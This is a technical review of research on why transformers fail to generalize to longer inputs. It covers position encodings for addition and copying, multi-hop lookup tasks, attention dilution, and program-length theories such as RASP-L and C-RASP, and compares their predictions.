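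In *Position Coupling*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) report a similar result without the extra zeros. They numbered the tokens of each training sum consecutively from a random starting point, which trains all the position vectors, but the models still generalized poorly to longer sums. An untrained position is enough to make addition fail, but training every position doesn't solve the problem, because the model also has to match digits in the same column.

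There are several ways to help with the matching:

- **Reversed digits.** Writing the units digit first lets the model compute each carry before it needs it. It also means that a digit's place value is simply its position within the number. In the usual order, a model reading from left to right cannot tell whether a first digit of 6 means 60 or 6,000 until it reaches the end of the number.
- **Index hints.** A letter before each digit marks its column, so 42+39=81 becomes a4b2+a3b9=a8b1. To write the digit after the last "b", the model looks for the earlier "b"s and reads the digits that follow them. This roughly doubles the length of the string, and the model has to write the hints as well as the answer.
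- **Abacus embeddings.** McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, put the same information into the position encoding. Digits with the same place value get the same learned vector. In training, the numbering starts at a random value from 1 to 100, so that the vectors needed for long numbers also get trained.
- **Position coupling.** Cho and colleagues give the same position number to all the digits in a column, including the answer digit. In 653+049=0702, for example, the units digits 3, 9 and 2 might all have position 8, the tens digits 5, 4 and 0 position 7, and the hundreds digits 6, 0 and 7 position 6.

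The main results on addition are as follows. An answer counts as correct only if every digit is right.

| Method | Digits in training | Digits in test | Accuracy | Summary of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index hints with randomized positions, Zhou and colleagues | 1–40 | 100 | over 98% | best of 10 |
| Abacus embeddings, McLeish and colleagues | 1–20 | 100 | up to 99% | mean of 3 |
| Position coupling, Cho and colleagues | 1–30 | 200 | over 95% | median of 8 |

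If errors are independent across digits, a model that gets 95% of 200-digit sums completely right can get only about one digit in 3,900 wrong.

The 99% accuracy for Abacus embeddings also depends on a change to the network. A standard transformer with these embeddings averaged 92.9% accuracy on sums longer than those in training, with up to 100 digits per number. Accuracy rose to 99.1% when McLeish and colleagues fed the input back in at every layer and ran the same block of layers more than once. Position coupling needed only one layer, and the chosen range of positions allowed sums of up to 200 digits.

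### Differences between runs

The best-of-ten result of Zhou and colleagues should be read with the most caution. Their recipe combined reversed digits, index hints, randomized positions and FIRE, a relative position encoding. FIRE divides each distance by the current token's position, on a logarithmic scale, so the ratio stays between 0 and 1 for any input length. With this recipe, models trained on up to 40 digits could add 100-digit numbers, 2.5 times the training length.

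All ten runs had almost no training error and were perfect on the trained lengths, but their accuracy on longer sums differed greatly. McLeish and colleagues describe a range from near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits to 0% at 90. Changing only the initial weights or only the order of the training data was enough to produce large differences. Accuracy on the trained lengths therefore did not show which runs had learned a method that would work on longer sums.

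How far the models extrapolated also depended on the training range. Models trained on up to ten digits did not generalize to longer sums. Those trained on up to 20 digits generalized to 25, those trained on up to 30 to 45, and those trained on up to 40 to 100. A researcher who trained only on sums of up to ten digits might have concluded that the recipe did not work.

Some of the other studies used longer problems to choose which saved version of each model to evaluate. Cho and colleagues chose the version with the lowest loss on 200-digit sums, and Sabbaghi and colleagues used a small set of longer sums. This is fine if the goal is to show that a transformer can learn to add long numbers from short ones. But it requires correct answers to some of the hard problems, which a developer would not have if people could label only the easy ones.

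### Carry chains in 40-digit sums

Sabbaghi and colleagues divide the difficulty of length generalization into positional structure and task complexity. For addition, positional structure means matching the columns. They measure task complexity by how many positions the model must use to determine one digit of the answer. For addition, this number is the length of the longest chain in which each carry depends on the one before.

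They tested the second part on its own by varying the carries in 40-digit sums. The model used a relative encoding and had trained on up to five digits. Accuracy fell little with long runs of columns that each produced a carry independently, but it fell sharply with long runs of columns adding up to 9, where a carry has to pass from one column to the next. Since all the sums had 40 digits, neither length nor new positions can explain the difference between short and long carry chains.

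This experiment is the counterpart of the first section's comparison of 999999+999999 with 999999+000001. It is strong evidence that step count can cause failure after the positional problem has been mostly solved. It does not separate the effect of the steps themselves from that of unfamiliarity with long chains, because five-digit training sums cannot contain chains longer than five, and random ones rarely contain chains even of that length.

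A further experiment suggests that familiarity with long chains matters. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained three models on 100,000 sums each, all with at most five digits. One was trained on random sums, another on equal numbers of sums at each level of complexity, and the third on a half-and-half mixture. The models trained on more long chains did better on 40-digit sums with long chains, including chains longer than any in training. The model trained on the mixture did best at most chain lengths. Adding hard short problems therefore improved performance on hard long ones, but keeping many ordinary random sums in the training data also helped.

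Zhou and colleagues seem to disagree. They found that errors were about equally common with and without carries, and concluded that carrying was not a major obstacle. However, they used random numbers, in which long chains of carries are rare. Their models also wrote the answer one digit at a time, starting from the units column, whereas Sabbaghi and colleagues' models produced all the digits at once.

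Writing the units digit first makes a long chain of carries much easier. Consider the tens column of 653+049, where the digits 5 and 4 add up to 9. Those digits alone don't determine whether there is a carry into the hundreds. But the model has already written the tens digit of the answer, 0, which is possible only if a carry came in and brought the total to 10. So there must also be a carry into the hundreds. The model can find each carry this way from a single column, however long the chain is.

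Cho and colleagues found attention patterns that fit this method in a small trained model. When the model wrote a digit, one part of its attention mechanism attended to the two digits in that column, and another attended to the two digits and the answer digit in the previous column. The number of steps still grows with the length of the chain, but the model does only one per output digit. Addition is therefore a poor test of long sequential computation when the output format is favourable.

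### How much of the solution the encoding provides

One can see a place-value encoding either as removing a confound or as giving the model part of the algorithm. The argument for the first view is that the encoding contains no information about arithmetic, such as what 7 and 5 add up to or when to carry. People also usually learn addition from numbers already lined up in columns, and we still say they do the addition themselves.

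The argument for the second view is that only a small task remains once the digits are matched by column. With the units digit first, each step adds two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, and short sums cover all of them. Zhou and colleagues also separate finding the right digits from adding them, and regard finding them as the main obstacle to generalization because the cases to be added are finite. On this account, the encoding provides the matching that the model would otherwise have to generalize to longer sums.

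Results on sorting support the second view. McLeish and colleagues trained models to sort up to ten numbers of up to ten digits each. When the numbers grew to 30 digits, accuracy was 68.6% with Abacus embeddings and 55.3% with FIRE, a general-purpose encoding. When the list grew to 30 numbers instead, accuracy was 9.7% with Abacus embeddings and 21.4% with FIRE. Abacus embeddings outperformed FIRE only on longer numbers, the kind of growth whose structure they describe.

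Chen, Liang and Lin (2025), in *On the Limitations and Capabilities of Position Embeddings for Length Generalization*, offer a theory of this division. They studied a simplified form of attention that depends only on position, and concluded that an encoding can help a model apply learned operations in the right places but does not give it new ones. If a longer problem needs an operation that the short ones never required, changing the encoding will almost never help. They proved this for the simplified model and conjectured a similar limit for ordinary transformers, with supporting experiments on several reasoning tasks.

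Both views are right, but about different questions. Place-value encodings are a good control for studying why ordinary transformers fail on long sums, and they show that the models could do the arithmetic but could not find the digits. The same results are weaker evidence about whether a model can work out a general method from easy examples, since the designer already knew the structure and built it in. Cho and colleagues describe position coupling as a way to build in known structure. It is much less clear how to design such an encoding for a task whose structure nobody knows.

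There is some evidence that models can learn the structure themselves. Chen and colleagues replaced their hand-designed position relations with learned ones and still got length generalization on a variety of tasks. In one version they also gave the model the size of each problem. This removes the need for fixed-width padding, but an ordinary model would again have to work out that information itself.

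### Copying as the limiting case

To copy a string, the model only has to find the next token and write it down, without arithmetic, search or branching. Any failure must therefore come from locating the token, handling the length or stopping at the right point, rather than from algorithmic difficulty.

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked three leading models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, to copy strings made of two symbols or to turn a list of measurements into a Python list. All three failed on a substantial fraction of inputs that fitted easily within the models' limits, and accuracy dropped further as the inputs grew, often to well below 50%. The inputs were deliberately repetitive, so these figures do not measure how well the models copy ordinary text.

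In a second test, Wen and colleagues made 1,000-symbol strings by repeating a block of 4 to 10 symbols, then flipping some of the symbols at random. The fewer symbols they flipped, the more repetitive the string was, and the less accurately all three models copied it. Length and positions were the same throughout, so neither can explain the trend. The models probably find the next symbol to copy partly by matching the surrounding text, which is ambiguous when the same passage occurs many times.

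Repetition and length are separate problems for small models trained from scratch. Models trained on random strings of up to 100 symbols copied similar strings perfectly but did poorly on repetitive ones. After enough training on strings in which one symbol was often much more common than the other, they also copied repetitive strings almost perfectly within the training lengths. But they still failed on longer strings with each of the four standard approaches to position that Wen and colleagues tried, including rotary encoding and no encoding.

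The remaining difficulty is that the distance between each token and its copy grows with the string. For a string of n tokens, it is n plus a constant. Wen and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer whose position encoding depends only on distance cannot copy every string of up to five symbols from a two-symbol alphabet. Two layers with a rotary encoding are enough in principle, so for larger models the problem is getting training to find a solution that the network can represent.

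Their solution, 2D-RoPE, arranges text in a grid. Each token has a row number, which goes up at every line break, and a column number, which restarts at zero on each line. The encoding applies rotary angles to rows and columns separately. If the copy is on the line below the original, each copied token is in the same column as its original, or a fixed number of columns away, whatever the length of the string. One-layer models trained on up to 100 symbols copied perfectly at more than 1,000 times that length, and 12-layer models did so at up to 100 times that length.

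The improvement carried over to language models trained on ordinary text. The table shows results for two models with 1.4 billion parameters, fine-tuned to copy strings of up to about 1,000 tokens in which one symbol was often more common:

| Length | Rotary encoding | 2D-RoPE |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 26.8% | 100% |
| 4,000 | 0% | 92.0% |
| 8,000 | 0% | 61.8% |

The two models had the same architecture and training data, so the encoding must account for most of the gap. Average accuracy on common-sense and language questions was similar (45.9% for rotary and 46.8% for 2D-RoPE), so the better copying did not reduce general ability.

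Copying consists almost entirely of matching each token to its original, so an encoding that lines them up nearly solves the task. 2D-RoPE also depends on the line break, and it lost most of its advantage on longer strings when Wen and colleagues replaced the break with an asterisk. A version that learns from the text when to start a new row still generalized, which suggests that a model can discover this alignment from short examples if its encoding can express it.

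## Hop tasks with the same number of steps but different dependence on position

In copying and addition, the token a model needs next is further away in a longer input. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) built two tasks in which that distance can stay the same. In both, the model starts at the last token and makes one to four jumps, called hops, back to an answer. In the number task, each token along the way gives the number of places to jump back. In the letter task, it gives the first letter of the token to jump to.

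Here is a two-hop instance of each, shorter than the 17-token sequences used in training:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number task | c | k | n | r | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Letter task | a4 | c2 | f1 | h3 | ba | df | ec | gd |

In the number task, the last token is 2, so the model jumps back two places to position 6. The token there is 3, so it jumps back three more, to position 3. The token there is the letter n, which ends the trail and is the answer.

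In the letter task, the last token is gd. Its second letter is d, so the next pair is the one that begins with d, which is df at position 6. The second letter of df is f, so the next pair is f1, at position 3. The hops stop at a pair that ends in a number, so the answer is f1.

Both trails go through positions 8, 6 and 3. If we swap the tokens at positions 3 and 4, the answer to the number task changes from n to r, but the answer to the letter task is still f1 because it depends only on the tokens' contents, not their positions.

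### Positional and symbolic heads

Urrutia and colleagues trained a separate 12-layer transformer with rotary position encoding on each task. Each model trained on 432,000 sequences, split equally among one, two, three and four hops, with labels only for the final answer. Each layer had one attention head, which computes one set of attention weights. They call a head positional if it attends to certain positions regardless of the tokens there, and symbolic if it attends to certain tokens regardless of their position. The number model used positional heads to follow the hops and symbolic heads to carry the answer through the remaining layers, while the letter model used only symbolic heads.

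The number model works through the trail from the far end. In the example, the head at position 6 attends three places back to the letter n and copies it. At position 8, the same head attends to position 6, which still holds a number, so it copies nothing. In a later layer, position 6 holds the n, so position 8 can copy it.

Each additional hop needs another layer of this kind. The number model learned one-hop problems first, then two-, three- and four-hop problems, while the letter model learned all four types at nearly the same time. Step count therefore predicted the order of learning only in the number task, although the trails were equally long in both tasks.

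### Extra symbols that the model never needs

To test length generalization, Urrutia and colleagues added symbols at the start of the sequence, before the part that contains the answer. In the example, we could put hundreds of tokens to the left of position 1 without changing either trail, including the number of hops and the length of each jump.

The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy up to a length of 850, about 53 times the training length. The number model barely generalized to longer sequences.

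The extra symbols are at distances that never occurred in training, though training with randomized positions could have included those distances. The distances were equally new in both tasks, so positional novelty alone cannot explain the difference in results. They reduced performance far more for the model that found its tokens by position.

However, each task had only one trained model, and the addition experiments showed that runs differing only in their random seed can extrapolate very differently. The vocabulary was also too small for longer jumps or trails, since it had numbers only for jumps of up to 16 places and the letter task used only eight letters. The test therefore provides no evidence about problems with more hops than those in training.

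### Attention dilution

Longer inputs are a problem for both kinds of head because every extra token reduces the right token's share of the attention, as Singh and colleagues found in their lookup task. The softmax function computes these shares from scores, giving a token with score s a share proportional to eˢ. If the other n − 1 tokens have equal scores, the right token's score must be ln(n − 1) higher than theirs to keep half of the attention. This difference is about 2.8 for 17 tokens and 6.7 for 850.

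A trained model cannot increase this lead indefinitely, because its scores have an upper limit. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that when the input comes from a finite vocabulary, the attention weight on every token eventually shrinks towards zero as the input grows. This is called attention dilution, or dispersion.

Dilution does not always cause errors. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that it need not change a layer's output. For example, if the extra tokens contribute nothing, the signal from the correct token only becomes weaker, and the transformer's normalization step can restore its strength.

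There are also ways to reduce dilution. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function that can keep attention concentrated on a few tokens however long the input is. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find documents in a growing collection to dilution. It describes a method that multiplies all scores by a factor proportional to log n, which makes the lead grow at about the required rate.

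Dilution affects the number and letter tasks alike, so it cannot explain why one model failed at lengths where the other succeeded.

### The gap between the best and second-best score

Urrutia and colleagues examined the score gap, the difference between the highest and second-highest scores. They constructed a one-layer solution for a single hop of each task, using a rotary encoding with only one angle, θ, per position.

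In the positional solution, the right token scores 1, and a token t places away from it scores cos(tθ). If θ is small, the right token's neighbours score almost as high. If θ is large, tθ soon passes a full turn, and some distant tokens score almost as high as the right one. With θ = 0.8 radians, eight places make 6.4 radians, slightly more than a full turn of 6.28, so a token eight places away scores 0.993. A token 55 places away scores 0.9998.

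No choice of θ avoids this, and the proof is short:

1. Take the angles reached after 0, 1, 2, …, n places. There are n + 1 of them.
2. Divide the circle into n equal arcs, each 2π/n wide. Two of the angles must fall in the same arc.
3. If those two are t places apart, then t places amount to a whole number of turns, give or take at most 2π/n.
4. Since 1 − cos x is at most x²/2, a token t places from the right one scores at least 1 − 2π²/n².

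The gap is therefore at most 2π²/n², which is about 0.07 for 17 tokens and 0.00003 for 850. A model can learn to multiply all its scores by a large constant, but that constant is fixed once training ends. Even a factor that grows with log n would not be enough, because the gap shrinks much faster than log n grows.

In the symbolic solution, the angle represents the letter instead. Eight letters are 45° apart, so a wrong letter scores at most cos 45°, or about 0.71, while the right letter scores 1. If the head ignores position, the gap between the right letter and the closest wrong one is 0.29 at any input length. If the head also rotates by a small angle θ per position, the gap is at most 1 − cos(ω − nθ), where ω is the angle between neighbouring letters, and it shrinks slowly as the input grows.

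The trained models used angles that fit this account. In the first five layers of the number model, the average angle was between 0.27 and 1 radian per place, while no layer of the letter model averaged more than 0.09. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) also provide causal evidence in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, where they controlled which angles a small model could use. Restricting the model to small angles hurt performance on a positional task, and restricting it to large ones hurt performance on a symbolic task.

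However, the formulas describe solutions with a single angle, whereas the trained models could combine 64. One layer of the letter model had an average angle of 0.0027. With that angle alone, the gap would close at about 290 tokens, but the trained model was still above 90% at 850 tokens, probably because a wrong token that matches at one angle usually doesn't match at the others. The 2π²/n² limit therefore plausibly explains why positional lookup is fragile, but it doesn't prove that every rotary transformer must fail at it.

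Other encodings may also avoid the problem. Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers to return the symbol at a given address, counted from the start of the input. They used inputs of 8 to 32 symbols and only the first 20 addresses. Models with a sinusoidal encoding, which gives each absolute position a fixed pattern of sine values, generalized to longer inputs. This task also requires lookup by position, so the number model's failure may be due more to rotary encodings than to positional lookup in general.

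### One-hop tests on commercial language models

Urrutia and colleagues also gave one-hop versions of both tasks to three commercial language models with reasoning switched off. The models had to answer with a single token. Mean accuracy over five runs was as follows:

| Model | Task | 12 tokens | 32 tokens | 100 tokens | 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Number | 98% | 45% | 8% | 6% |
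| GPT-5.4 | Letter | 96% | 99% | 85% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | Number | 55% | 23% | 7% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Letter | 87% | 96% | 66% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Number | 40% | 15% | 6% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Letter | 92% | 88% | 86% | 80% |

The pattern matches that of the small models, but the comparison is weaker for three reasons. First, the number of places to count back grew with the input, so longer number problems were harder in a way that the controlled test had ruled out. Second, two of the models did poorly on the number task even with only 12 tokens, so length cannot be the whole explanation. Third, Urrutia and colleagues kept only models that scored at least 85% on the letter task at length 16, but set no such requirement for the number task. This favours the letter task, and it excluded Qwen 3.6 Plus, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

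Altabaa and colleagues' address task, in which a model must return the symbol at a given address, provides independent support. Without reasoning, none of the five language models they tested could do this reliably on a 128-symbol input, though they had some success on short inputs. With reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks in their collection at that length. The weakness therefore concerns what a model can do before it writes any intermediate steps.

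### More hops at a fixed length

The reverse control keeps the length fixed and varies the number of hops. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) did this in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* with a task called k-hop induction. One hop means finding the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol and moving to the symbol just after it.

In the string c a b d a c b a, the last symbol is a. The previous a is at position 5, and the symbol after it, c, is the one-hop answer. That c is at position 6. The previous c is at position 1, and the symbol after it, a, is the two-hop answer. Each hop combines lookup by content with lookup by position, because the model must find the most recent earlier match and then read the symbol after it.

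Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer can follow k hops with only ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, because it can combine hops instead of following them one at a time. Once every position stores the result of one hop, the next layer can look up the result stored at the position where that hop landed, which gives two hops. The layer after that combines two of these results into four hops, and the number keeps doubling with each layer. They also proved that, for models of limited width, the depth must grow with log k if a standard conjecture about parallel computation is true.

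They then trained transformers on 100-token sequences with an alphabet of four symbols. Each model trained on a mixture of 0 to 16 hops, and the input included the number of hops. The largest number that a model handled well doubled with each added layer:

| Layers | Hops handled well |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | up to 2 |
| 4 | up to 4 |
| 5 | up to 8 |
| 6 | up to 16 |

At 16 hops, the four-layer model got 61% of its answers wrong. All the sequences had the same length and used the same positions, and all the hop counts occurred in training, so the failure cannot be due to length, new positions or unfamiliar hop counts. This is good evidence that the number of dependent steps can itself make a task too hard for a network of a given depth.

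The total distance back to the answer still increases with the number of hops. In random sequences of this kind, each hop goes back about three places on average, so the answer to a 16-hop problem is about 48 places back. However, the individual hops don't get longer, and total distance would not easily explain the doubling pattern. The attention patterns of the six-layer model also closely matched the doubling method.

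A later result in *Reproducing Recurrent Transformers* (2026) fits the formula, which gives seven layers for 32 hops and 256 tokens. In a test of that size, a six-layer transformer reached 61% accuracy and a one-layer transformer 47%. Models that applied a single layer six times reached about 66%. These figures come from single runs.

### Enough layers but too little to learn from

A transformer with enough layers may still fail to learn the solution. Altabaa and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on k-hop induction, using the same input length for training and testing. According to the formula, four layers are enough for two or three hops. Yet the models solved two-hop tasks only when the inputs were eight symbols long, and they never solved three-hop tasks. Small transformers did generalize to longer inputs on one-hop tasks.

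The training data probably explain much of the difference. Altabaa and colleagues trained each model on a single hop count, using at most 65,536 sequences and labelling only the final answer. Sanford and colleagues mixed all the hop counts, labelled every position and used 3.2 million sequences.

Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) support this explanation with a theoretical result in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*. They studied a related task with k lookups in a row, where half of each lookup is specified in the input and the other half is fixed but hidden. A transformer with about log k layers can represent this task. But they proved that, for a broad class of learning methods resembling gradient descent, training only on k-step examples requires either data or computation that grows exponentially with k. The requirement becomes polynomial if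 the training data also include easier examples with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k steps.

In practice, easier examples may help less than this. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2-style models to answer two-, three- and four-hop questions without writing intermediate steps. The training data required grew exponentially with the number of hops, and starting with easier questions reduced this requirement but did not remove it. The number of layers required grew linearly with the number of hops rather than logarithmically, so in some hop tasks the doubling method is either unavailable or not learned.

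## Predicting length generalization from the program a task requires

The hop tasks separated input length from the number of steps and from how each step finds its token, but each comparison needed its own pair of tasks. A general measure of algorithmic difficulty would let researchers predict on which tasks a model will generalize to longer inputs. The best-known proposal measures the length of the shortest program for the task, written in a language whose instructions match what a transformer can do.

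### The RASP-L conjecture

RASP is a programming language in which each line corresponds to roughly one transformer layer. A program can change each token separately, or move information between tokens with an instruction that imitates attention. It has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. In *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2024) removed the operations they found transformers do not learn reliably. In their version, RASP-L, all values are small whole numbers. A program can compare two positions or step to the next one, but it cannot do other arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

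They conjectured that a transformer that has mastered its training lengths will probably also handle longer inputs if three conditions hold:

- A single transformer can represent the solution for every length.
- The solution has a short RASP-L program.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

One of their tasks is counting. Given 2 and 5, the model has to write 2 3 4 5 and stop. This program chooses each token:

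1. Find the start of the problem, and read the first and last numbers.
2. Look at the previous token. If the list has not begun, write the first number. If the token equals the last number, stop.
3. Otherwise, write the number that is one higher.

The task requires the same program for lists of any length. Models trained on lists of up to 50 numbers were nearly perfect on lists of 100. When all the training lists had the same length, the models did not generalize to other lengths at all, presumably because shortcuts could then fit the training data.

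Zhou, Bradley and colleagues shifted the training problems randomly within the input window, which trained every position vector. Untrained positions therefore cannot explain the difference in results between tasks. Models generalized on counting, finding the most frequent symbol and copying strings without repeated symbols, all of which have short programs. They failed on addition, parity and copying strings made from only two symbols, which have no short programs.

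The researchers chose the six tasks, so sorting them into two groups is weak evidence. Changing a task's format to make its program shorter or longer gives better evidence. The index hints are letters that mark matching digits, as in the addition experiments described earlier.

| Task and format | Expected effect | Result at length 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition with index hints, units digit first | Shorter program | Most runs perfect after training on more than 40 digits, even on the longest carry chains |
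| Addition with index hints, usual digit order | Longer program | No generalization on the longest carry chains |
| The same, with all lengths of carry chain equally common in training | Fewer shortcuts fit the data | Generalization on the longest carry chains |
| Parity with a scratchpad that lists only the ones, by their hints | Shorter program | All runs perfect after training on up to 45 bits |
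| Most frequent symbol, with a scratchpad listing every count | Longer program | Worse than with no scratchpad |

The last result is the most surprising, because a person would write out the counts, and doing so gives the model more supervision. A transformer can compare frequencies internally, but writing each one as a number takes extra computation.

The table covers only slight extrapolation, from 45 to 50 in some cases. The conjecture is also hard to refute. Nobody has a practical way to find the shortest program that fits a given training set, so a defender can blame any failure on too little variety in the data. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say in advance what variety a task needs, or how far a model will generalize.

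### A theorem about an ideal learner

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, formalized and proved the conjecture using a more precise language, C-RASP. At each position, a C-RASP program computes counts and true-or-false values. It moves information between positions only by counting how many positions so far meet some condition. To check whether a string contains "ab", for example, it marks each b immediately preceded by an a, counts the marks, and accepts if there is at least one. In Huang and colleagues' version, conditions can also depend on position, but only in a repeating pattern or within a fixed distance.

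The theorem is about an ideal learner that, for each window size n, is given the correct output for every input of up to n/2 tokens. Among the transformers that reproduce all these outputs, it picks the simplest or very nearly the simplest. Simplicity means few layers and attention heads, small weights, low numerical precision and little attention between distant positions. If the task has a C-RASP program, then once n is large enough, the transformer it picks is correct on all inputs of up to n tokens.

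The proof works by elimination. The simplicity requirement leaves only finitely many algorithms that the learner could choose. Each wrong algorithm fails on some input of finite length, and the learner discards it once the training inputs are that long.

The theorem assumes that training shows a model every short input and finds the simplest transformer that fits them, but real training does neither. It also covers only transformers with learned absolute position encodings or no position encoding, and it gives no value for "large enough". A model might still generalize from length n/2 to n on a task that has no C-RASP program.

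Huang and colleagues proved that the transformers covered by the theorem cannot copy arbitrary strings. In such a transformer, the second half of an input of 2N tokens can use at most C log N bits of information from the first half, where C does not grow with N. Those bits can distinguish about Nᶜ different first halves, but copying requires distinguishing all 2ᴺ binary strings of length N, so the model must fail once N is large. The same argument shows that these transformers cannot add arbitrarily long numbers.

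Huang and colleagues tested the theory on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize. The models trained on lengths up to 50, and the final test used lengths from 101 to 150. The researchers found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. Models with a learned absolute position encoding generalized on the 13 languages that have programs but failed on the other four.

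One of the four languages contains the strings of a, b and e whose last letter other than e is b. A person reading from left to right has to remember only one letter, so C-RASP does not measure what people find difficult. The predictions were impressively successful, but Huang and colleagues used longer problems (up to length 100) to choose their training settings, as some of the addition studies did.

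### Randomly generated programs

*Beyond Memorization* (Cheng, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Washington, tested the RASP-L conjecture on automatically generated tasks. Cheng combined RASP-L instructions into 1,382 tasks on strings of 0s and 1s, keeping only the shortest program for each. Transformers trained on 137 of these tasks were almost perfect at the training lengths but had close to 0% accuracy on longer strings.

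In about 13% of the tasks, the models wrote the correct symbols but did not stop in time. Cheng showed how much this matters with the task of finding the most frequent symbol:

| Required output | Accuracy at lengths 41–50 | Accuracy at lengths 91–100 |
|---|---|---|
| The symbol, once | 98% | 92% |
| The symbol, repeated to the length of the input | 0% | 0% |
| The repeated symbol, with the output cut at the right length | 93% | 90% |

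The other 87% of tasks are probably weaker evidence against the conjecture than Cheng claims. The conjecture is about programs that choose the next token, whereas Cheng's programs turn a whole input into a whole output. For copying, a whole-sequence program only has to return its input. A program that copies token by token must find its place in the input at each step, and the conjecture predicts failure when there are only two symbols. Many of Cheng's tasks probably have the same difficulty.

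Cheng's attention instruction also lets a position use later tokens, which RASP-L does not allow. The thesis gives training lengths of 21 to 30 in one chapter but implies lengths up to 20 in another. If the first range is right, the models were never trained on short strings, and the counting experiment suggests that training on a wide range of lengths is important. The thesis shows that a short program for the whole input-output mapping is not enough for length generalization, but it is weak evidence against the original conjecture.

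### Seven theories compared

Altabaa and colleagues compared C-RASP with six other theories. Three of them (star-free languages, the circuit class AC⁰ and a communication model called BAPO) assume that attention selects individual tokens, so they wrongly predict that majority is hard. Two more, the circuit class TC⁰ and a model of parallel computing called MPC, allow so much computation that they predict success on almost every task. The last, sensitivity, is based on how often changing one bit of the input changes the answer.

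In the length tests, each model trained on 8,192 examples of sizes 8, 16, 20, 24 and 32 and was tested on sizes up to 256. Altabaa and colleagues tried nine position encodings and three model sizes, with five runs of each combination. They counted a task as solved if at least one of the 135 runs kept 90% accuracy at every test size. Accuracy was scaled so that guessing scores zero for most tasks.

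| Task | C-RASP prediction | Solved up to size 256? |
|---|---|---|
| Are all bits 1, or is any bit 1? | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes |
| Parity | No | No |
| AND or OR of a few bits at fixed, hidden positions | Yes | Yes |
| Parity of a few bits at fixed, hidden positions | Yes | Yes |
| Binary addition | No | No |
| Brackets of one type, limited nesting | Yes | No |
| Brackets of one type, unlimited nesting | Yes | Yes |
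| Brackets of two types, limited nesting | Yes | No |
| Brackets of two types, unlimited nesting | No | No |
| One hop | No | Yes |
| Two hops; three hops | No | No |
| Does a graph contain a given connection? | No | No |
| Does a path join two points (two versions)? | No | No |

C-RASP correctly predicted the outcome for 13 of the 16 tasks, more than any other theory. Star-free languages gave correct predictions for 10, and AC⁰, TC⁰, MPC and BAPO for 8 each. Sensitivity gave correct predictions for five of the six tasks it covers. These scores are less impressive than they look, because predicting failure for every task would have been correct for 10.

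Altabaa and colleagues left out the tasks that look up symbols by address. The theories' predictions are for addresses that grow with the input, but the length tests used only addresses 0 to 19 so that longer inputs would not add new ones. Besides the single lookup described earlier, some models generalized when they had to take the AND of the bits at several addresses.

A "yes" in the table can be based on very few successful runs, such as one in 135 for one type of bracket with unlimited nesting. The "no" for finding a connection in a graph also depends on the training labels. When Altabaa and colleagues put the question first and labelled every connection instead of only the final answer, one configuration generalized to size 256.

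The bracket results are odd because limited nesting should be the easier case, and every theory that covers it predicts success. After each bracket, the model had to list the tokens that could come next. With one type of bracket and unlimited nesting, it only needs to know whether any brackets are still open. With nesting limited to four levels, it also has to recognize when exactly four are open.

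Attention computes proportions more easily than counts. Four open brackets are a fifth of a 20-token sequence but a fiftieth of a 200-token one, so a threshold on that proportion learned at one length would be wrong at another, much as in the counting shortcut for parity. This explanation is plausible, but Altabaa and colleagues did not test it.

C-RASP's wrong prediction for one hop is easier to explain. Its counting instruction corresponds to attention spread evenly over earlier tokens, so C-RASP cannot model attention that selects tokens by their content. For a family of lookup tasks of size m, Altabaa and colleagues proved that a C-RASP program must grow at least in proportion to 2ᵐ/m, while a single ordinary attention head only needs a width proportional to m. A task can therefore require a very long C-RASP program and still be easy for a transformer.

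### Tracking a state at equal length

The theories also suggest a comparison in which the inputs have the same length and vocabulary. Consider two tasks, each with 120 possible tokens:

- In the dial task, each token turns a dial with 120 settings by some number of places.
- In the rearrangement task, each token is one of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects.

In both tasks, the model reads n tokens and outputs the final state, which takes n updates when working from left to right. Mathematicians call such tasks word problems for groups, where a group is a set of changes that can be combined and undone.

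The order of the turns does not affect the dial's final setting, so a model can count how often each turn occurs and add everything up in parallel. But order matters when rearranging objects. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two and then the last two gives BCA, while doing them in the opposite order gives CAB. A model can still save time with the doubling method described for hops, but the number of layers this takes grows with log n.

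Altabaa and colleagues point out that, assuming a standard conjecture about circuits, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the rearrangement task at every length. This limit does not apply to the dial task. If a model solved the dial task but failed on rearrangement at the same length, input length, new positions and vocabulary size could not explain the difference. The likely cause would be how much of the computation has to be done step by step. MPC and BAPO do not capture this difference because they limit communication between positions but allow unlimited computation at each one.

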